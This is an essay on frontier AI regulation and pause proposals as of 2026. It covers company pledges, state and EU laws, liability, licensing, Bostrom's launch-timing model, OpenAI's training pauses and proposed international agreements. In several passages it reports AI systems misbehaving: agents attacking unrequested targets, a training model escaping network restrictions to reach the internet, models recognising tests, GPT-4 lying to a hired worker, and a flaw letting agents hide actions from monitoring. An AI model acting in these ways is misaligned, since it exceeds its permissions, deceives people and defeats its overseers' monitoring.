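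The weakened pledges are documented, but accounts of Anthropic's lobbying conflict. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger Californian law than the one that passed. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can support a bill while trying to narrow parts of it.

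Anthropic gave The National no immediate comment on the statement, but Amodei had already answered similar charges from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. In the reply, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints, Amodei said that Anthropic had its strongest class of models in February but offered it only to selected partners until June so that they could fix their software first, and that it probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so. He also said that the company's filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point. He accepted that the company could have handled some matters better, including a letter to Congress in which it blamed misconfiguration for its models' break-ins. He defended the new safety policy as necessary flexibility.

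In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also explains why he thinks one careful company can improve the others. He describes asking new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies take an interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

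The argument that fixed rules age quickly is strong when applied to tests and thresholds. In 2023 nobody could have written good tests for the models of 2026, and a company that kept to the old ones would now be measuring the wrong things. But a promise to stop when safeguards are inadequate doesn't go out of date in the same way, and Anthropic dropped that promise when keeping it would have become more burdensome.

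The companies' behaviour in 2026 fits this reading. They often held back when they judged it right at the time. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised concerns, and in late November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The companies have been much less reliable about promises that limit their choices in advance, but rivals and regulators can plan only around promises of that kind.

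### Making the developer argue its case

In a safety case, the developer has to argue from evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, whereas under most safety rules an inspector looks for faults. Britain adopted the method for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must submit a safety case to the regulator, which can reject it.

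In November 2026, OpenAI introduced safety cases, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. These measures apply to internal deployment, which many laws barely cover. Unlike in the oil industry, OpenAI both writes its safety cases and decides whether they are good enough, so for now they are well organised but voluntary.

Anthropic's August report has much the same structure and makes it easier to see where such an argument can go wrong. It breaks the claim that the risk is low into eight smaller claims. One is that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment affecting everything they do. The evidence for this comes from experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how the company trained these models, and direct tests of their behaviour.

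Four lines of evidence are worth much less if they could all fail together. Suppose each is four times as likely to turn out well if the model is sound as if it isn't. Starting from even odds, four independent good results would give odds of 256 to 1 that the model is sound, or about a 0.4% chance of hidden trouble. If one blind spot could mislead all four, they count as little more than one, and the odds are only about 4 to 1, or about a 20% chance of hidden trouble. These figures are invented, but Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could be such a blind spot. A good reviewer would spend most of the time on that possibility. The report includes a review by Claude, but Claude is poorly placed to settle the question.

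### Laws that make companies disclose

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

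One clause lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million from a company that breaks its own published framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the company still writes the framework, and it can respond by writing one that carries less legal risk. Calvin accused Anthropic of being the first to do this, with a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended that document too, on grounds of flexibility.

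The maximum fine for one violation is also small. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it listed its shares, about 80,000 times that amount.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

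The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, and must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market.

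For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, a 3% fine would be €900 million, enough to get a board's attention, but the steps reported up to November were only requests for information. The Act is also weakest on models that companies never sell, because it largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. A company could run its most capable model in its own laboratory for months without most of these duties applying.

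### Paying for the damage

Enforcing liability doesn't require a new agency. Someone harmed by an AI system can sue its developer. In an ordinary negligence case, they have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Because the standard is reasonable care rather than a list of tests, it doesn't go out of date as the technology changes. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of America's Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the Commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable.

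Four advocacy groups tried a bolder use of the courts on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop what they call an "unlawful path to disaster". They quote leading figures at all five companies on how severe the threat is. These warnings are useful evidence, since a defendant cannot easily claim that nobody foresaw a danger its own chief executive has described in print. But courts usually deal with harm that has already occurred, and they may well decide that preventing a possible disaster is a job for legislators. A ruling that used executives' warnings against their companies could also lead them to stop warning people.

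Even if courts worked perfectly, liability would not deter companies enough in the worst cases, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Anthropic, for example, was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed. Suppose a $10 billion safeguard would cut the chance of a $15 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. It would save the world $15 billion on average, so the company ought to buy it. But the company can lose at most a tenth of the damage, so its own expected saving is $1.5 billion, and a firm that cared only about money would not buy the safeguard. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if insurers were willing to price the risk, but nobody would be left to make a claim after a disaster that killed everyone.

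### Permission first, and what Congress has done

Licensing is the strongest instrument because a developer has to wait until any doubt about a model's safety is resolved, or until the regulator decides to accept the remaining doubt. Drug companies and aircraft makers work under such rules. China comes closest to licensing AI. Since 2023 it has required a security assessment and registration before companies offer the public generative AI services that could sway opinion, but those rules mainly address what a chatbot might say.

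The stage at which developers need a licence matters a great deal. A licence for release would not cover unreleased models, even though they are now the strongest and companies use them to build their successors. A licence for training would cover them, but the regulator would have to judge a model that doesn't yet exist, probably from the size of the training run and the developer's record. The regulator could instead require permission before wide internal use, when there is a finished model to test and few people depend on it. That seems the best place to start, although the regulator would need staff who can assess the evidence as well as METR can, and even METR could not confidently rule out misalignment.

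Licensing also raises, more than any other instrument, the old suspicion that incumbents support regulation to keep out competitors, because a small company is less likely than a large one to survive a six-month wait for approval. Requiring licenses only above a high threshold would help, since few small companies train frontier models.

Amodei now supports something close to a licence. In June he asked for the government to have the power to block releases. His November outline for a federal law includes risk assessments, embedded evaluators, and mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. It also includes limits on the speed of progress, which are a separate issue.

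Congress has not passed a law that sets safety duties for frontier developers, and neither chamber appears to have passed such a bill. Migineishvili and colleagues describe national policy as largely stalled, while the number of state laws related to AI rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 in 2024. Congress refused the Trump administration's request for a ten-year ban on state AI rules. The White House (2026) then put forward a national policy framework, which was still a proposal in July.

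A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. It would have replaced significant parts of state law, and critics said it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing. That is a fair test for any federal bill, since a weak national law that overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act would leave American developers with fewer duties than they have now.

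Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn, doubts that any of these instruments will be enough unless the companies change how they think. In an essay that Mowshowitz discusses in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson urges people to look past specific rules to the companies' culture. Mowshowitz agrees that people determined to game a rule will manage it. Regulators can't legislate a safety culture, but they can change the consequences of ignoring employees who care about safety, so the whistleblower clause in SB 53 may matter more than its fines.

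## Should development be slowed, and when?

Amodei's outline for a federal law would also limit how fast companies may improve their models. People disagree about speed at least as much as about audits and fines. Most hold one of four positions.

| Position | What developers could still do | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | Everything, often with government help | There would be no restriction |
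| Pace | Build stronger models, but more slowly | Safety work catching up with each model |
| Pause | Run and study existing models, but not train stronger ones | A date, or rules that make training safer |
| Prohibit | Build AI short of superintelligence | Evidence of safety and public support, or nothing |

OpenAI and Anthropic say they are pacing development. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, August 2026) reported that they had begun delaying some models and offering others to selected partners first, and that OpenAI had paused some work, but that neither was stopping.

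People who want to speed up AI development point to what AI could do for medicine and science, and to the danger of China developing advanced AI first. Amodei (2026) wants to slow down, but the medical argument is personal for him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In an earlier interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said he understood the harm of slow progress but didn't want to take needless risks with a technology that could threaten civilisation.

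### Six months in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

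No company paused. Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, that month. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. Agreeing to the pause might therefore have changed little for OpenAI, but he didn't agree to it. Max Tegmark, who runs the institute, told *The Guardian* that September that he had never expected the companies to stop, because competition was too intense. He also said the letter had made politicians pay more attention than he had expected. The Bletchley summit followed in November, though ChatGPT's popularity would probably have led governments to get involved anyway.

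*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes pausing when a model shows dangerous abilities instead of on a set date. Developers would test their models for such abilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause some research and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume once they had studied the new ability and met agreed safety thresholds. Nobody would have to guess in advance when a pause would be useful, but the scheme needs reliable tests. Models have since become better at recognising when they are being tested.

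### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the same institute published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, signed it, as did Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

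The two conditions are separate, so the ban would stand if scientists were satisfied and the public was not. The drafters did not say how to measure either consensus or support. If Irving is right that people can't settle the basic disputes about AI until it is too late to change course, scientists won't reach a consensus soon, and the ban would last for decades. Its scope is also hard to define, because companies could go on building ordinary AI but may not know before training whether a system will be superintelligent. A workable ban would have to stop training somewhere short of superintelligence, and the drafters did not say where.

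Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to stop much earlier. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can be sure what goals a system ends up with. They argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, whoever built it, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. They propose a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs and research into better algorithms. Including algorithms makes the ban far more intrusive, but if they were left out, better algorithms would let developers do the banned work with fewer and fewer machines. Bostrom observes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps after a team of genetically engineered geniuses has worked out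 how.

Calls for a ban reached Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI until the government had written safety rules, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. The pause would apply to models that fall short of superintelligence, which the *Statement* left out. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published the same month, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

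Even people building the technology now say similar things. In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating a deal with China.

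### Pacing the frontier

Amodei gave two reasons in September for slowing down. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minor, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

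He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Frontier companies admit embedded evaluators, who can check whether the companies keep any promise to slow down.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

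Competition law makes the second step difficult, because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product may count as a cartel. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Amodei asked for waivers, while Altman replied that companies could start safety work without waiting for an exemption or a new law. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time for better alignment, more testing, more careful operations and more research into what happens inside models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

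Amodei's November essay proposes legislation to control the pace of AI development. Of its five principles, the first three, on risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, are mostly ways of finding out what companies are doing. The other two concern speed. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the fourth would limit self-improvement by making a company that had trained a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Under the fifth, regulators could block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, which makes sense because models improved so much in 2025 without larger training runs.

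If each generation of AI has to wait before it can help with the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 60-day wait allows six. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. The company finished three models in about four months in 2026, or roughly one every six weeks, so a 14-day wait would take up about a third of the usual gap between models, while a 60-day wait would be longer than the gap.

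The wait limits the number of rounds but not how much a company gains in each, since its staff could keep working with the previous model. Somebody would also have to define "much more capable", or a company could avoid the wait by training a series of models that each improved only slightly on the last. Amodei proposes no figures for the capability thresholds either.

Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei says the delay is not a response to any incident. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. Amodei presents all these steps as experimental, so rivals can't count on them lasting.

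Karpf objects to Amodei setting the pace at all, because Amodei's company is winning the race under the current rules. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. A pause that bound everyone would address only the first reason. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still oppose it, and wants him to say so.

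### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He says slowing down to fix their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

Some people who worry more about AI than Amodei does share his view of the 2023 letter. Mowshowitz wants much tougher limits, but in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he calls the letter a mistake and says he thought so at the time. Musk, who signed the letter, responded to the September essay with "Dario is right", though he was endorsing the new proposal and may not have meant to disown the letter.

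The letter's signatories proposed uses for the extra time Amodei asked about. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to write shared safety protocols for auditors to check. They also wanted governments to set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, settle who is liable for harm and fund safety research. Most of this work doesn't require a highly capable model. More than three years later, the United States still has no federal safety law for frontier developers, and the EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Six months would not have been enough to finish the work, but the people doing it could have used the time.

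Amodei's argument about alignment research is stronger, though he overstates it. Before GPT-4's release, testers from the group that later became METR gave it a task that required it to pass a test meant to keep out bots. With some help from the testers, the model hired a person online to pass the test and, when the worker asked whether it was a robot, claimed to have a visual impairment. Researchers could have studied even this crude lie. But the behaviour of the 2026 models gives them far more to study, and a researcher choosing one year to stop and study would certainly choose 2026.

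But time gained early isn't necessarily wasted. If a pause had set every later model back by six months, the AI of summer 2026 would have arrived in early 2027, and governments would have had six more months to prepare for it. Developers would probably have made up some of that delay, because chips would have kept improving. Bostrom fears that such catching up could make a pause dangerous, because AI could leap forward when the pause ends. He also fears that people who sit through a pause that seems pointless will refuse a later one that would help.

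Supporters and opponents were already debating these points in 2023. *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that work would move to places outside the pause. A supporter replied in the comments that this assumes arms control is impossible, and that the aim was to stop larger models immediately as a first step to a global moratorium. Another commenter asked how likely a moratorium was when the leaders of America, China and Russia had all called AI strategically essential. The dispute is unresolved, and it is a better reason to doubt the 2023 proposal than the weakness of the models.

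### Surgery with a deadline

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to calculate when to launch superintelligence. Bostrom compares the decision to that of a patient with fatal heart disease considering risky surgery, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to be able to prevent most of those deaths. His calculation takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who are already alive.

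Suppose people now have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, average life expectancy is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This exceeds 40 years when *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. By this calculation, only someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares should prefer never to launch.

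But hardly anyone has to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 the rate afterwards. The risk of disaster shrinks at a rate *r*, where *r* = 0.1 means a fall of just under 10% a year.

Consider somebody deciding whether to wait a little longer when the risk is 50%. At that point, waiting gains them life at a rate of 71 years per year of delay. Of this, 70 come from the falling risk (0.1 × 0.5 × 1,400), and one is the year they live through in the meantime. The cost is 17.5 years, because they have a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that would have had a 50% chance of giving them 1,400 years. Waiting is clearly worthwhile. At a risk of 10%, the gain is only 15 years and the cost is 31.5, so they should already have launched.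 The two are equal when the risk reaches

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

With *r* = 0.1, this is about 19%. The derivation in the paper's appendix also gives the wait from a starting risk *p*₀ as (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]. From a starting risk of 50%, the wait is about nine and a half years. The table applies both formulas to other cases.

| Rate *r* (yearly fall in risk) | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
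|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (2%) | 54% | None | None | 19.7 years |
| 0.05 (5%) | 32% | None | 8.7 years | 18.1 years |
| 0.1 (10%) | 19% | 0.3 years | 9.5 years | 14.2 years |
| 0.3 (26%) | 7.5% | 3.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.9 years |
| 1 (63%) | 2.4% | 2.1 years | 3.0 years | 3.5 years |

The best wait before launching is short when safety research is very fast, because most of the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The wait is longest when research moves at a speed in between. If the risk falls by 10% a year, Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity would mean launching within months, while Irving's estimate of 50% would mean waiting nearly a decade. A paper that many readers took as a case for rushing therefore supports a long delay if Irving's estimate is right and safety research makes steady progress.

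Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. He expects the fastest gains in the first weeks or months after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can examine the system itself. He expects about another year of fast progress, then several slower years, and finally very slow progress. He sums up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause usually comes late and lasts for months or a few years, and in some cases developers should hurry to reach the point where it begins.

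Bostrom also models periodic safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its real risk. The best plan is then to launch after good results and keep waiting after bad ones, instead of setting a launch date in advance. He notes that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision. OpenAI released Astra despite its testers' doubts, which suggests that developers may not do this.

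### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom's results depend heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. In a variant, he supposes that superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives. Launching now then beats never launching only if the risk is below 33%. With the same 20-year gain and *r* = 0.1, the timing formula implies that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 7%, which takes 20 years from 50%.

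The model also assumes that people die sooner than they do. A constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of the population dies every year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75%. With 0.75% in the formula, the launch point falls to about 6% and the wait from 50% grows to about 21 years. Most deaths come in old age, so the death rate among people alive today will rise, and the best wait on Bostrom's own terms lies somewhere between 9 and 21 years. Better medicine would lengthen it further, because people who expect to live longer lose less by waiting.

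Bostrom's model leaves out future generations, which is surprising because his earlier work emphasized them. Suppose a planner regards the loss of everyone who might ever be born as ten times as bad as the loss of everyone now alive. With Bostrom's other assumptions and *r* = 0.1, the wait from a starting risk of 50% grows from nine and a half years to about 41, and the risk at launch falls below 1%. In the model, nearly two-thirds of today's population would have died by then. Bostrom says he left future generations for later work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this infuriating because a reckless launch might leave no time for that work.

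Bostrom also writes as if one person could set the date, though he admits that nobody can and that different people should want different dates. By his formula, with *r* = 0.1 and a 50% risk, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch within a month, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. He argues that a society that prioritizes the worst off should launch earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. The argument is serious, but it treats an elderly person's stake in the future as ending with their own life.

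People care about more than years of life. A grandmother who would personally gain from a gamble may still want her grandchildren to grow up. Bostrom replies that younger people love their parents too, so these concerns roughly cancel out. That reply covers only people who are already alive. Haggstrom thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of universal death they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks a majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes the risk.

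Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A government might exempt its armed forces and so push AI towards weapons. A short moratorium might become a permanent ban, and enforcing it might require a dangerous amount of state power. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to give up part of its lead, because that kind of pause ends when rivals catch up. But the leaders are only months ahead, so they have little lead to give up.

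A simpler test of whether to delay counts only lives. If superintelligence would prevent all deaths from its first day, an assumption that favors launching, a year of waiting would lose about 62 million lives, or about 0.75% of humanity. Waiting would therefore save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects a year of safety research to reduce it by a tenth of its level would gain about five points by waiting. With a starting risk of 1%, the same research would gain only a tenth of a point, so by this test that person should launch.

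### Two short pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its model Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The two pauses were small, but they count in favour of if-then commitments, since OpenAI had written down the trigger beforehand and acted on it.

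OpenAI says its slowdown came at "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

The wider pause came in September, after a research model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the public internet on the 20th. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to halt all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested its defences by attacking them. It also abandoned the model involved. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional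 safeguards". Training resumed on 1 October, so the wider pause lasted 11 days at most.

OpenAI made good use of the pause. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems and barred training from the live internet. It also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

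But the pause mainly tested whether a company can repair its security quickly. The training signal had correctly penalised the model for what it did, and the model did it anyway. Eleven days was too short to find out why, which is the kind of question Amodei wants a year or two to study. OpenAI also judged for itself when it was ready to resume. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research later reported weaknesses they had found in its internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

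The trial provides even less evidence about how a long pause would affect a company's competitive position. OpenAI could lose 11 days and stay among the leaders, but losing a year would be different if Meta, Google and the Chinese developers kept training.

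## What agreements between states have been proposed?

A company that stops training for a year may lose its lead to a developer in another country. Its government can't order a foreign company to stop, so it would have to reach an agreement with that company's government, as the United States tried to do for atomic weapons with the Baruch Plan. The table shows six proposed agreements on AI, starting with the least demanding for states.

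| Design | What a state gives up | What it gets | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Almost nothing | Evidence that doesn't come from a company or a rival | The UN has one |
| Hotline and incident alerts | Some secrecy after an accident | Less risk that a rival mistakes an accident for an attack | The US and China have agreed in principle |
| Limits on military uses | Some speed in battle | The same restraint from its enemies | Two more years of talks, and one spoken understanding |
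| Inspectorate | Secrecy about its data centres and models | Knowledge of what others are building | Proposals only |
| Cap or ban on training | More capable AI and, for a leader, its lead | Protection from everyone else's most dangerous AI | Proposals only |
| Joint laboratory | Control over its own frontier projects | A vote and a share of the results | Proposals only |

### Agreeing on the facts

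Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is will struggle to agree on limits, so some people want to start with shared evidence. They usually point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. In September 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for candidates for a similar panel of 40 independent experts on AI. He described it as "the world's early warning system and evidence engine", according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

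The panel advises the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that every country can attend. The first session was held in Geneva in July 2026, and its agenda included the panel's preliminary report. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, concede that UN processes are slow, but note that no club of powerful states or companies can offer every country a seat.

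The panel's main weakness is its limited access to evidence. Climate scientists can take their own measurements, but the best evidence about frontier AI is inside a few companies. Even METR could publish only part of what it saw at Anthropic. The panel could also do its job well and still change little. Chesterman points out that governments find it difficult to act on climate change despite a fairly clear scientific consensus.

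### Telling each other about accidents

An AI hotline would let governments contact each other in an emergency, like the direct line Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. If an American company's AI agents broke into the control system of a Chinese power grid by mistake, for example, Chinese officials would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether they were under attack.

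Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). In Washington that September they agreed to add a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that neither government explained what counts as an incident or which agency would answer.

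Defining an incident matters more for a US-China AI hotline than it did for the US-Soviet hotline of 1963, because both sides could recognise a missile launch. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. An American official who had to settle that question during an emergency might well decide to say nothing. The hotline also depends on companies promptly reporting incidents to their own governments.

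On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries also expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the hotline was working. Still, the hotline requires so little of both sides that it could survive a bad year in their relations, unlike any more ambitious agreement.

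### Paris and Bridgetown

On 9 November President Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, mostly by video, and some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the first signatories:

- six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
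- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- four civil society groups: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but were not among the first signatories. Bessent attended for the United States, but the American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that the list of participants included no official European Union representative, although the EU has stricter rules on general-purpose AI than any of the participants.

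The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), they will publish the non-sensitive results in one public collection. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders test their systems and to include ways to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

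Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call, and that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market. That requirement would be a real penalty if a large market imposed it. The EU already can, because its AI Act allows the Commission to order a model's withdrawal.

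On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight. By the end of the summit his request was milder, and dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as calling on states "to begin discussions". States could easily begin talks within a year, but finishing a framework in that time would be remarkable, since the IAEA's founders needed nearly four years. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push.

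### Keeping people in charge of weapons

For more than a decade, diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human control. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states later added a ban on blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

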